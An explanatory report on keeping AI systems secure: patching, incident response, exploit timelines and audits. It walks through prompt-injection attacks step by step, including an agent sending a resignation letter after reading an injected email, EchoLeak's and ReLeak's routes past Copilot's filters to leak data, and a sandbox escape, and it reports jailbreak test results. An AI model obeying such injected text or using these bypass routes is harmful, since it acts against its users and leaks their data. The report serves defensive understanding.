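# Keeping AI security defences current: patching, testing of updates and incident response

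## What an AI system is made of and how its security faults are fixed

Keeping an AI system secure means finding and repairing its flaws, releasing the repairs and dealing with attacks that still succeed. Most of the methods come from ordinary software security, where engineers have released fixes for decades. These methods work poorly for one component, the language model that runs a chatbot or an AI office assistant. A language model is a program that acquired its behaviour by training on text, so nobody can fix a flaw by finding the faulty rule inside it and correcting it.

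Providers and deployers share the work of fixing an AI system's security faults. A provider develops a model or serves it to others, as OpenAI and Microsoft do. A deployer builds or runs an application on a provider's model. If a law firm gives its staff an email assistant that a start-up built on another company's model, both the firm and the start-up are deployers.

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a browser, a code runner or a mailbox, over several steps. OpenAI's web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has a built-in agent that views web pages and makes clicks and keystrokes in the user's own browser, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reports an internal OpenAI test in which the user wanted an out-of-office reply. While scanning the inbox, the agent read a stranger's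 message containing instructions for it to send the chief executive a letter of resignation, and it sent the letter.

In this attack, which security researchers call prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Besides email, the text can be in attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents or forum posts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. Criminals have started to try prompt injection. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to work on both human readers and AI assistants.

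### The layers of an email assistant

The assistant's lowest layer is the model weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that the provider sets during training and that determine what text the model produces. The best-known attack on this layer is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what its safety rules forbid. An early one, nicknamed DAN, used role-play to get past ChatGPT's content rules. The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection. Attackers can also poison the training data, for instance so that a secret trigger phrase makes a classifier pass harmful content as safe, or they can steal the weights. Providers respond to jailbreaks by training the model further, and to poisoning by returning to an earlier, clean version. Theft has no comparable remedy, because fixing the flaw that allowed it does not recover the stolen copy.

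The next layer above the weights is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the application's developer places before every conversation ("you are an email assistant; never share passwords"). Users sometimes get a model to reveal it, and injected text can override it. The system prompt is easy to change because it is only text, but that also makes it weak protection, since the model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of words.

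Many systems add a guardrail, a separate filter that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. The filter is often a small classifier model. Attackers get past it by rewording their prompts, and the system's operator can then retrain it on the new wording or add a rule.

The assistant also draws on retrieved documents and memory. When the user asks about a project, a search component finds relevant emails and files and pastes them into the model's input. Some assistants also keep notes from one conversation to the next. An attacker can poison either source by planting text in it. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, sorts them by how long they persist, which is useful for planning cleanup. A plain injected prompt lasts for the session, while a poisoned document index or memory keeps doing harm until somebody finds the bad entry, deletes it and rebuilds the index.

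How much damage any of this can do depends on the model's tools and credentials. A tool lets the model act (send mail, run code, open a file), and a credential is the key or account under which it acts. The usual fault is too much access. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* gives an everyday example. Microsoft says that Copilot, its office assistant, reads only what the user already has permission to see, but old sharing links and oversized groups give employees permission to see far more than anyone intended. The fix is administrative work on permissions, which retraining the model cannot replace.

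An AI system runs on ordinary software: the web server, the code libraries, the framework that connects the model to tools, and the cloud machines that host everything. These parts have the same kinds of bugs as other software. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws, across 11 agent frameworks, that could let an attacker run their own code on the machine.

| Layer | Typical fault | Typical fix | Who can apply it |
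|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Jailbreaks; poisoned training data; theft | Further training; return to an earlier version; tighter access to the files | Provider |
| System prompt | Injected text overrides it; users extract it | Rewrite the text | Whoever built the application |
| Guardrail | Reworded attacks pass through | Retrain the filter or add rules | Whoever operates the filter |
| Retrieved documents and memory | Planted text | Delete it, rebuild the index, reset the memory | Usually the deployer |
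| Tools and credentials | More access than the task needs | Remove tools, narrow permissions, replace keys | Deployer; provider for built-in tools |
| Software and hosting | A bug in a library, framework or server | Install a corrected version | Whoever hosts that part |

### EchoLeak, an attack through several layers

Real attacks tend to cross layers. The best-documented example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at the company Aim Security found in January 2025. This Copilot could read mail but could not send it, so an attacker who wanted the user's secrets needed another way out. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the chain:

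1. The attacker sends an email whose instructions read like a normal request to a human colleague. Microsoft's guardrail, a classifier for injected prompts, lets it through.
2. The user later asks Copilot a work question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files, and the email's instructions lead it to put confidential details inside a web link in its answer. An output filter removes such links, but only in their common format. The attacker specifies a rarer one.
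3. The email asks for an image instead of a link, because the chat window loads images automatically. The user no longer has to click on anything.
4. A browser rule blocks images from unknown websites. The attacker routes the request through a Microsoft Teams preview service, which is on the approved list, and that service fetches the attacker's address with the secret in it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and reported no sign that anyone had used it in an attack. Like other software vulnerabilities, the flaw received a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

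The link filter and the approved list are ordinary code and configuration, and an engineer can say exactly what was wrong with them. The filter missed a link format, and the list trusted a service that would fetch any address. But nobody can point to where the mistake is in the classifier or the model.

In December 2026, much the same research team, by then part of Cato Networks, published three new ways to steal data through Copilot with a single email. Simonovich (2026) presents them in *ReLeak* as a sequel to EchoLeak. In the first, Bing fetches the attacker's image address, as Teams did in 2025. In the second, Copilot writes the address into a Word or PDF file, which a Microsoft background service then opens. The third sends the data out from Copilot's code runner, bypassing the network limits that should have isolated it. Microsoft had patched all three by mid-November, according to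 Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The method of entry had hardly changed since 2025. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* quotes the researchers' finding that Copilot refused a blunt instruction but followed the same request once they worded it as a routine business requirement.

### Why repairing a model differs from repairing code

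A patch is a change that removes a known flaw from software, a guardrail or a model. A mitigation limits the harm a flaw can do without removing it. Engineers can usually hope for a patch when the flaw is in code, but they mostly get a mitigation when it is in a model's learned behaviour.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who publishes as David C, gives the clearest account of why prompt injection can't be fixed the way SQL injection can. SQL injection is an old attack on websites in which the attacker types a database command into, say, a search box, and the database runs it. A parameterised query prevents this by passing the site's command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database can never execute the input. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the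 next piece of text from all the text so far, whether that text is the developer's instructions or a stranger's email. Training a model to favour the developer's instructions, or marking the email as untrusted, makes an attack harder but not impossible.

Another Copilot attack, ChatMate, exploits both kinds of flaw. Researchers at the security company Rubrik hid instructions in a document that led Copilot to break out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs code. The breakout relied on a path-traversal bug in Microsoft's hosting software, according to HeadTopics' Japanese report *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出*. Such a bug lets a program accept a file path that leads outside the folder it should stay in. Microsoft fixed the bug in April 2026. An engineer can fix this type of bug by finding and correcting the line that fails to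 check the path, then confirm the fix with a test that reliably fails before the correction and passes after it. No equivalent test exists for the other flaw, which is that Copilot follows instructions in documents.

CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, warns investigators to keep a model's raw outputs, because the same input and system prompt will not generally produce the same answer twice. Engineers therefore measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim. An update to a model lowers this rate.

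How much a lower rate helps depends on how often the attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose an update cuts p from 20% to 1% (invented figures). This helps considerably against a single email, but an attacker who sends a hundred still has a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent. A hundred copies of one email may all fail for the same reason, while an attacker who rewrites the email after each failure will do better than the formula suggests.

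OpenAI trained an Atlas update directly against attacks like the resignation email, and eWeek quotes the company as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

David C advises putting the effort into safeguards outside the model, which behave the same way every time. He likes a rule from an online exchange between two developers: a model processing a party's text should have only that party's privileges. A stranger cannot send mail from the user's account, so an assistant reading a stranger's email could not either. The rule would stop the resignation letter however cleverly the attacker worded it. It would also stop the assistant from answering that email unaided, which is a large part of what people want an assistant for.

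This is probably the best approach available, though EchoLeak and ReLeak suggest it is incomplete. Those attacks sent data out through image loading, a document scanner and a code runner, without needing a tool for sending mail. Microsoft already had safeguards outside the model on two of these routes, the browser rule for images and the network limits on the code runner, but the researchers got around both. Such safeguards can have flaws, and each new feature can add another route for data to leave.

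### Who applies the fix

A deployer usually cannot change the model's weights, because the provider keeps them on its own servers and the deployer sends text in and gets text back. If the provider has published the weights, a deployer with the skill and hardware can retrain its own copy. CoSAI accordingly makes providers responsible for the model's robustness, its safety training and the servers it runs on. The organisations that build on the model or use it are responsible for prompts, application-level filters and detecting incidents.

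Deployers have even less to do when they use a finished product like Copilot. Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, an advisory on another 2026 flaw, states that customers do not need to take any action. This spares them the delays of installing updates themselves, but they must wait for the provider to fix a flaw. Until then, a deployer who learns of it can narrow the assistant's permissions, disconnect tools or switch the assistant off.

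### The security cycle and the stages of incident response

Security teams repeat the same steps. They find a flaw or hear of one from an outsider, fix it, test the fix away from real users, release it, and monitor the running system for trouble. Monitoring matters more than usual with AI because a prompt injection seldom works the first time, and David C points out that failed tool calls in the logs may be a sign of an attacker who is still refining the wording. When an attack gets through, the team responds and uses what it learns to look for more flaws, but attackers also learn from each attempt and often adapt faster.

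The standard American reference for incident response is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The previous edition, from 2012, described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. It suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a team could finish with one in a day or two. In the third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) note that recovery now often takes weeks or months, and they replace the cycle with six functions that run all the time. Govern (set policy and responsibilities), Identify (know the risks) and Protect (put safeguards in place) cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Under this model, teams apply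 lessons as soon as they learn them, without waiting for recovery to end.

The new scheme still uses the older terms. Containment means stopping the harm from spreading, which for the email assistant may only require disconnecting the send tool. Eradication means removing the cause: responders delete the planted email, clear any memory it contaminated, replace exposed credentials and fix the weaknesses the attacker used. Recovery means restoring normal service and confirming that it works. A plan for AI systems has to add a good deal to this outline, most of all for eradication. Responders can delete the email, but the model's tendency to follow similar emails remains in its weights, and the deployer has to decide how much access to give the assistant when it returns to service.

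## How quickly new attacks appear and how long fixes take

The exposure window is the time from when an attack becomes usable to when the fix is running on the affected system. Defenders spend that time noticing the flaw, building a fix, testing it and getting it installed.

The slowest step depends on the system. Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot four months after its discovery, but customers had nothing to install. When organisations run the software themselves, a fix may be ready the day the flaw becomes public and still be missing from millions of machines days later.

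### The arithmetic of the window

Suppose attackers try a prompt injection 50 times an hour against the users of an email assistant, and 20% of the attempts work, so ten succeed every hour. (All figures in this example are invented.) If a team needs 24 hours to notice the attack, 12 to build a new filter rule, 5 to test it and 24 to get it onto every server, the fix takes 65 hours and 650 attacks succeed in that time. If another team completes the same steps in 2, 6, 4 and 4 hours, the fix takes 16 hours and 160 attacks succeed.

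Each hour saved on any task prevents ten successes. If the slower team noticed the attack at once, it would prevent 240 of the 650. Skipping testing would prevent only 50, and the team might release a filter that blocks real mail.

The calculation treats every hour and every success as equal, but they rarely are. Attempts usually multiply as news of an attack spreads, so the last hours of a window can be the worst. If all the attempts target one mailbox, the first success comes after about six minutes on average, and the attacker may not need another. Cutting the window from 65 hours to 16 therefore mostly protects people the attackers haven't reached yet.

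The usual measure of how long fixes take, mean time to remediate, starts when someone discloses the flaw, which is often too late. Nathan Smolenski, security chief of the vulnerability-management company Qualys, argues in Help Net Security's *Qualys CISO on what security teams can do as exploit campaigns grow* (2026) for counting from the moment an exploitable flaw is present in the company's own systems, which may be long before disclosure. This better reflects how long the company was exposed, but it is harder to measure because the company often learns the starting date only afterwards or never.

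### How fast attackers moved in 2026

Marimo is an open-source notebook in which data scientists write and run code. Its built-in terminal did not check whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run commands on the machine. The maintainers disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-39987, on 8 April 2026. Paganini (2026) reports in *CVE-2026-39987* that the security company Sysdig saw the first attempt to exploit it 9 hours and 41 minutes later, although nobody had published exploit code. The attacker took less than three minutes to steal credentials. The target was a honeypot, a decoy that Sysdig had set up to record attacks. SC Media's *Marimo vulnerability exploited within hours of disclosure* reports that the attacker explored it by hand.

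A patch can reveal even more than a description, because attackers can compare the old and new code to see what changed. After WordPress released an emergency fix on 17 July, the first attacks came about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026), which relies on observations by the security company Patchstack. *wp2shell in the Wild*, by ELLIO, a company with 700 decoy sensors, puts the first probe at 08:12 UTC the next morning. Both can be right, because each company sees only the traffic that reaches its own equipment, and a reported "time to first attack" is the time until someone's sensor detected one.

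In May, researchers tested how quickly they could turn a patch into an exploit for Drupal, another system for building websites. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to watch for the patch and work backwards from it, and had a working exploit 51 minutes after the patch was published. One of them describes the experiment in SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook* and estimates that an expert would have needed at least a couple of days without AI. A person had to step in at one point when Claude got stuck. The researchers had also prepared in advance because Drupal had announced the release date, but attackers could read the same announcement.

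The largest case of the year was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. They let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Researchers found the flaws in August and kept them secret while the PHP Foundation prepared patches, but details leaked piece by piece. The timeline below combines *PHP2Shell*, by the web traffic filtering company Fastly, with Amazon's observations as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

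| Time (UTC), October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | One of Amazon's honeypots records an exploitation attempt |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers circulate on forums, without technical details |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | One of the research teams mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon's honeypots record further exploits |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
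| 21 October, 13:34 | GitHub publishes advisories on both flaws |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The PHP Foundation releases the patches |

Dick O'Brien, an intelligence analyst at Symantec, said in a talk in Dublin on 11 November that the first reported attempts came 19 minutes after the bug became public. That figure relies on Infosecurity Magazine's report of the talk, and it depends on which row of the table counts as "public". If the release of the patches counts, several attackers had a head start of about twelve hours. Moses, writing for Amazon, says the attempt of 17 October came through a commercial anonymising network while the flaws were still secret, and Amazon doesn't know how the sender learned of them.

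Attempted attacks rose quickly once the patches were out. Cloudflare, which also filters web traffic, counted thousands in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and hundreds of thousands within two hours.

Most of this traffic did no known harm. About a third of the requests that Fastly recorded from tools named after PHP2Shell described themselves as defensive checks and behaved that way. By the afternoon of 26 October there was still no public report of a successful break-in at a real organisation, according to SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency. A researcher at Perplexity had recorded 35 successful takeovers, all on honeypots that he had deliberately made easy to attack. Break-ins often come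 to light weeks later, so the lack of reports was only weak evidence that none had happened, but it does show that attempts can far outnumber known victims.

IT Brew's *How CISOs can prepare for a new wave of AI-discovered software vulnerabilities* (2026) reports the shortest figure in circulation, from Palo Alto Networks, which found some attackers scanning for newly announced flaws within 15 minutes. This figure also needs caution, because scanning finds the machines worth attacking, but the attacker still needs an exploit that works on them.

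### The Zero Day Clock

Individual cases can't show a trend, so people usually cite the Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard created by Sergej Epp, the security chief of Sysdig. For each flaw with a known exploit, it measures the time from the flaw's publication in the US vulnerability database to the earliest exploit in its sources. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, the dataset has 3,515 pairs of flaws and exploits, and the median time fell from 771 days for 2018 to 84 days for 2021. O'Brien cited the dashboard's averages of one week for 2025 and one day for 2026, and its estimate of one minute for 2027.

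The one-minute figure is an extrapolation. According to one version of the dashboard's methods page, the forecast comes from fitting an exponential curve to the yearly medians, which assumes they fall by the same proportion each year. The averages O'Brien cited don't fit such a curve. Going from a week to a day is a sevenfold drop, and another sevenfold drop would give about three and a half hours in 2027. Reaching one minute would take a 1,440-fold drop in a single year. The forecast has also changed since March 2026, when the dashboard put the one-minute average in 2028.

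*Zero Day Clock* (Jericho, 2026) gives the most detailed criticism of the dashboard. Jericho works on VulnDB, a commercial vulnerability database that competes with the dashboard's sources. He points out that the dashboard defines the end point in one place as a confirmed attack and in another as the availability of an exploit, which can come much earlier. The starting date is also unreliable, since a CVE entry can appear years after the flaw became public. An error in that date can make an ordinary flaw count as a "zero-day", one that attackers used before disclosure. The dashboard counted 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB counted 89.

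Jericho objects mainly to the chart's early years. Hardly anyone kept systematic lists of exploited flaws in 2018, so the long delays at the start of the chart may partly reflect late record-keeping. For example, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the Marimo flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 23 April, 15 days after disclosure, according to the GCVE database. Anyone relying on that list alone would record a delay of 15 days when the actual delay was less than ten hours. The error could be far larger for a 2018 flaw that nobody listed until years later.

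The most recent year has the opposite problem, in that it will always look faster than it turns out to be. Tom's Hardware describes a chart on the dashboard in which no flaw from 2026 stays unexploited for longer than six weeks, compared with about 24% of those from the year before. But the dataset contains only flaws that attackers have already exploited. If attackers first exploit a 2026 flaw in 2027, it isn't in the data yet, and adding it will lengthen the average time to exploitation for 2026.

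The result also depends on which average is used. The dashboard's median had already reached zero by 2023, according to the security company StackHawk, and it can't go lower because the method counts every attack before disclosure as zero. The mean has no such floor, and StackHawk reports that it has gone negative. Qualys also found an average time to exploit of minus one day in its own data, as IT Brief New Zealand's *Qualys warns attackers exploit flaws before disclosure* (2026) reports. Even when the average is negative, defenders may have time to patch most flaws. Suppose, in another invented example, that attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after disclosure and a tenth flaw a hundred days before. The average is minus one day, yet defenders have ten days to deal with nine of the ten. The dashboard's mean leaves out the extremes, which guards against a single outlier like this one, but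 it still doesn't show how much time defenders have for a particular flaw.

StackHawk cites an analysis by Google's threat intelligence team in which attackers exploited 12% of the flaws within a day of the patch, 29% within a week, 56% within a month and the rest later. A company that patched everything within a week would have fixed about 70% of the flaws before attackers exploited them.

These figures leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have attacked. Smolenski, who has a product to sell, says that under 1% of the flaws disclosed in 2025 posed an active risk. The lists of exploited flaws also suggest that the share is small. CISA's list had 1,536 entries in March 2026 and VulnDB's had 6,810, both covering many years, while the industry body FIRST expected around 66,000 new flaws in 2026 alone. So attackers exploit some flaws within a day, but defenders have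 difficulty knowing which ones.

Nearly everyone who publishes these numbers has a commercial interest in them. Sysdig, Qualys, Patchstack and Symantec offer protection, and Jericho's employer offers better data. Even so, attackers probably do exploit flaws sooner than they used to. Jericho thinks the chart shows mostly skewed data, but he expects language models to make complex exploits much quicker to write, and the Drupal experiment is direct evidence that they do. The cases from 2026 justify planning for an attack on the first day when a serious flaw affects software that faces the internet, but they don't support a forecast that the time to exploit will fall to one minute.

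The dashboard can't measure how long most jailbreaks take to fix, because they seldom have a CVE entry or a clear disclosure date, and there may be no single moment when a fix is complete.

### How long defenders take

PHP2Shell also shows how long defenders can take to fix a flaw. The PHP maintainers had known of the underlying problem for two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. They hadn't seen it as urgent, and they debated how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. After researchers showed in August that an attacker could exploit the problem, the patches took about two more months.

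Everyone who runs PHP then had to install the release. Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* reports that two days after it came out, the scanning company Censys still counted more than 34.4 million vulnerable installations. Many of their owners couldn't simply install the new release, because 73% of PHP installations ran versions the maintainers no longer supported.

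The broadest figures on patch installation come from the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*, as cited by Jones, an adviser at the security company Tanium. Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches, making this method more common than stolen passwords for the first time in the report's nineteen years. Organisations had patched only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% a year earlier. The list covers flaws that attackers are known to use, so a low patching rate is more worrying than it would be for disclosed flaws in general.

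The share of vulnerabilities patched can fall because companies patch more slowly or because the list grows faster than their staff can work through it. Qualys's data suggest that the growing list is at least part of the explanation, since the number of vulnerabilities its customers closed rose 6.5-fold over four years and they still fell behind. The 31% is a share of breaches, so it could rise because attackers exploit more flaws or because they steal fewer passwords.

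AI tools that find flaws may widen this gap for a while. They help software makers produce more patches. But they don't help customers deploy those patches any faster, as Daniel Bechenea of the testing company Pentest-Tools says in ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*.

### Patching or mitigation

O'Brien concluded in his Dublin talk that organisations "can't patch their way out of AI". If an exploit can arrive within minutes, no team can build, test and install a fix in time, so defences must already be in place. He wants companies to measure their mean time to mitigate instead of their mean time to patch. He lists measures that don't require knowing about a particular flaw, including blocking programs that behave suspiciously, letting only approved programs run, giving every agent and credential the least access it needs, inspecting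 data before it leaves a device, and tying each action by an agent to a named person.

He supported this with the September attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, in which AI agents carried out the attack after the break-in and the defenders needed more than a day to contain them. The example supports his list better than it supports his metric. If people take hours to start responding, a mitigation they apply after the alarm will also be late.

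PHP2Shell is a fair test of the argument because most servers already had a general defence against this kind of attack. Address space layout randomisation changes where a program's code and data sit in memory each time it starts, so an exploit that relies on a fixed location usually fails. A researcher quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* thinks this partly explains why so few attacks succeeded. Although nobody had designed this mitigation for these flaws, it gave operators more time to patch millions of machines, as O'Brien recommends.

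The randomisation gave defenders only limited time. Within days, the security company VulnCheck had built an exploit that bypasses it, and another company, Trail of Bits, said it had one that works on standard production servers. Neither was an attack on a real victim, but they show that the flaw could still be exploited despite the randomisation and that only the patch would remove it.

Mitigations aimed at the particular flaw stopped working sooner. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* reports that attackers altered their requests to get past Cloudflare's filters for PHP2Shell traffic, so Cloudflare had to keep updating the filters. Fastly saw one scanning tool go from version 4.0 to 7.2 in about eleven hours and concluded that filters based on a tool's name become outdated within a day. The surest mitigation was to take the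 website offline until the patch was ready, which protected French public administrations and the University of Vienna.

The researcher behind the Drupal experiment takes a position between the two, calling mitigation "a bridge, not a substitute for patching" in the SC Media column. The researcher proposes that companies record a state between open and closed for each flaw that qualifies, "unpatched and mitigated". The researcher also recommends giving someone the authority to restrict or switch off the vulnerable feature as soon as there is a credible warning, while others prepare the permanent fix. The team should then attack its own mitigation, including with variants of the known exploit, and check that legitimate use still works.

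The earlier example shows why both measures matter. Suppose the slower team notices the attack after 24 hours and spends two more hours restricting what the assistant can do, which cuts the success rate from 20% to 2%. By then 260 attacks have succeeded. Another 39 succeed in the 39 hours before the fix is running, for a total of 299 instead of 650. If the team instead counts the problem as solved at hour 26 and never installs the fix, one attack an hour still succeeds, and the total reaches 650 after about 17 days. A manager who looks only at time to mitigate would see an excellent result of 26 hours in both cases.

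For most software, this settles the dispute in favour of mitigating first, then patching, and recording how long each takes. The dispute remains open for flaws in a model's learned behaviour, which may never be fully fixed because further training only lowers the attack success rate. For the model, time to mitigate is therefore often the only one of the two that can be measured, and the limits on what the assistant may do have to stay in place after the update.

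## Security audits and reports from outside researchers

If defenders find and repair a flaw before any attacker has a working exploit, there is no exposure window. Organisations look for flaws by auditing their own systems, and outside researchers report some of what the audits miss. Software companies have used both methods for decades, but they are harder to apply to a model's learned behaviour than to code.

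### The steps of an audit

A security audit is a planned examination of one system by the organisation's own specialists or a hired firm. For example, a law firm might order an audit of an email assistant that runs on another company's model.

Auditors begin by listing every model in the system with its exact version, along with the system prompt, the tools, the data sources and each part's permissions. The list tends to be longer than the owner expects, since the guardrail is often a model too. In the EchoLeak attack, the stolen data left through a Teams preview service, which few people would have considered part of Copilot.

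The auditors then write a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, what those people want and what they can already reach. For example, a stranger can email the firm, while an employee can type to the assistant directly. For each possible attacker, the auditors trace a path from the text that person controls to the harm the firm fears. If an assistant reads strangers' email, opens client files and can send data out of the firm, a stranger has a complete path to stealing client data. If the firm can do without one of these abilities, removing it closes the path, even if the model is poor at resisting injected text.

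Configuration and code review covers the ordinary software. Auditors read the code that connects the model to its tools, check the libraries against the catalogue of known vulnerabilities, look for unneeded permissions and make sure the logs record tool calls. Such a review could have caught the path-traversal bug behind the ChatMate attack.

Adversarial testing, often called red teaming, is the main way to examine a model's learned behaviour. Testers try many attacks on the system, repeat them because outputs vary, and report the attack success rate. They need to test the whole assistant as well as the model behind it, because the harm an attack can do depends on the tools the assistant can use.

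The auditors then rank their findings by severity so that the firm knows what to repair first. Security teams have settled ways of doing this for software but not for models. Microsoft (2023) rated manipulated answers by whom they affect. It left out cases where only the attacker sees the answer and gave a higher rating to answers that reach other users or influence decisions about them. This works for prompt injection but less well for jailbreaks, where the attacker reads the answer and may use it to harm somebody else.

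Anthropic has drafted a scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, running from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Assessors score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily attackers can get hold of it. They may raise the resulting level, for instance when no quick mitigation exists, but may not lower it. A rating can go out of date even when the model stays the same. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak that gets a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021 but rates zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

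Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and says that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. The company had recently disputed the severity of a reported jailbreak of its model Fable 5 that led to a US government order restricting access, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

After the repairs, the auditors test again with the original attack and variations of it, because a retrained filter may have learned to recognise only the original wording.

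### What a clean result means

An audit can prove that a flaw exists and, in ordinary software, can sometimes prove that a flaw is absent. For example, if an AI assistant's account has no permission to delete files, no email can cause the assistant to delete them.

Auditors can only make statistical statements about a model's behaviour. If n independent attack attempts all fail, the usual upper limit on the true success rate p is the value at which n failures in a row would have a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 failed attempts, the success rate could still be 1%, which is too high if an attacker can try hundreds of times. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 failed attempts.

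Even this limit applies only to the version the auditors tested and to attacks like the ones they tried. It doesn't cover attacks tailored to this assistant's defences or techniques invented after the audit.

### Testing three versions of a model

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) shows how much can change between versions. Franco, who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the newest.

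The test used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A separate model, whose safety training had been removed, turned each request into two kinds of jailbreak attempt against all three models. In adaptive search, the attacking model kept rewriting its prompt in response to the answers it got. In one-shot persuasion, it reframed the request once, without feedback. This made 15,652 attempts per model. Five judge models from different companies reviewed each apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four of them found the answer harmful.

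| Attack success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of attack | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Cybersecurity requests | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Child-safety requests | 10.78% | 5.15% | 5.02% |
| Criminal and economic requests | 8.21% | 1.72% | 13.52% |

The success rate fell by half from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled with Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that the newest model lost most of the improvement, but by these figures it lost all of it and has a higher rate than Opus 4.8.

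The change varied by subject. Fable 5.1 kept nearly all of the gain in cybersecurity, and under adaptive search, attacks using child-safety requests succeeded about half as often as they did against Fable 5. But it became far more vulnerable to attacks on other subjects, and those involving psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time. Fable 5 was the most robust model overall but the worst of the three on misinformation. A law firm and a children's tutoring service could therefore reasonably choose different models.

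Part of the difference comes from how often each model replied. Opus 4.8 answered 91% of the attempts, Fable 5.1 answered 76% and Fable 5 answered 56%. Among answered attempts, adaptive search succeeded at similar rates against all three models (10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1%, in order of release). Fable 5's advantage under that attack was therefore mostly that it replied less often, which may also have left some harmless requests unanswered. Under persuasion, the models differed even when they did reply, with success rates among answered attempts of 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%, in the same order.

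Franco saw only the text that came back, so the method can't distinguish the model's own refusals from those of a filter in front of it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that block many cybersecurity requests, and these classifiers may partly explain the very low rate in that category.

Another limit of the study is that all the judges were automated, and nobody checked their verdicts by hand on a large scale. The judges differed in strictness, with one confirming 20% of the cases it saw and another 66.5%. Fable 5 comes out best however many judges have to agree. The order of the other two models depends on how many votes are required, and Opus 4.8 looks slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if one or two are enough.

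A more serious problem is that Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, so a better attacker could explain some of the rise. Franco argues that a better attacker would have raised the success rates of both attacks about equally, but the rise was concentrated in persuasion. This is only partly convincing, since a new model may simply be better at writing persuasive prompts. The improvement on child safety is stronger evidence that the model itself changed, because a better attacker wouldn't make its target safer. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how large the loss was, but Franco hasn't done so.

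### How often to audit

Franco concludes that a security assessment holds for only one version, and that an operator who relies on it for the next release is taking a risk. The doubt about the attacking model affects the size of the loss at Fable 5.1 more than this advice. An operator could not have told from the name "5.1" that persuasion might now work. Franco did not test the new model until some months after the others, so a firm with a yearly audit could have run it for a long time while relying on the old result.

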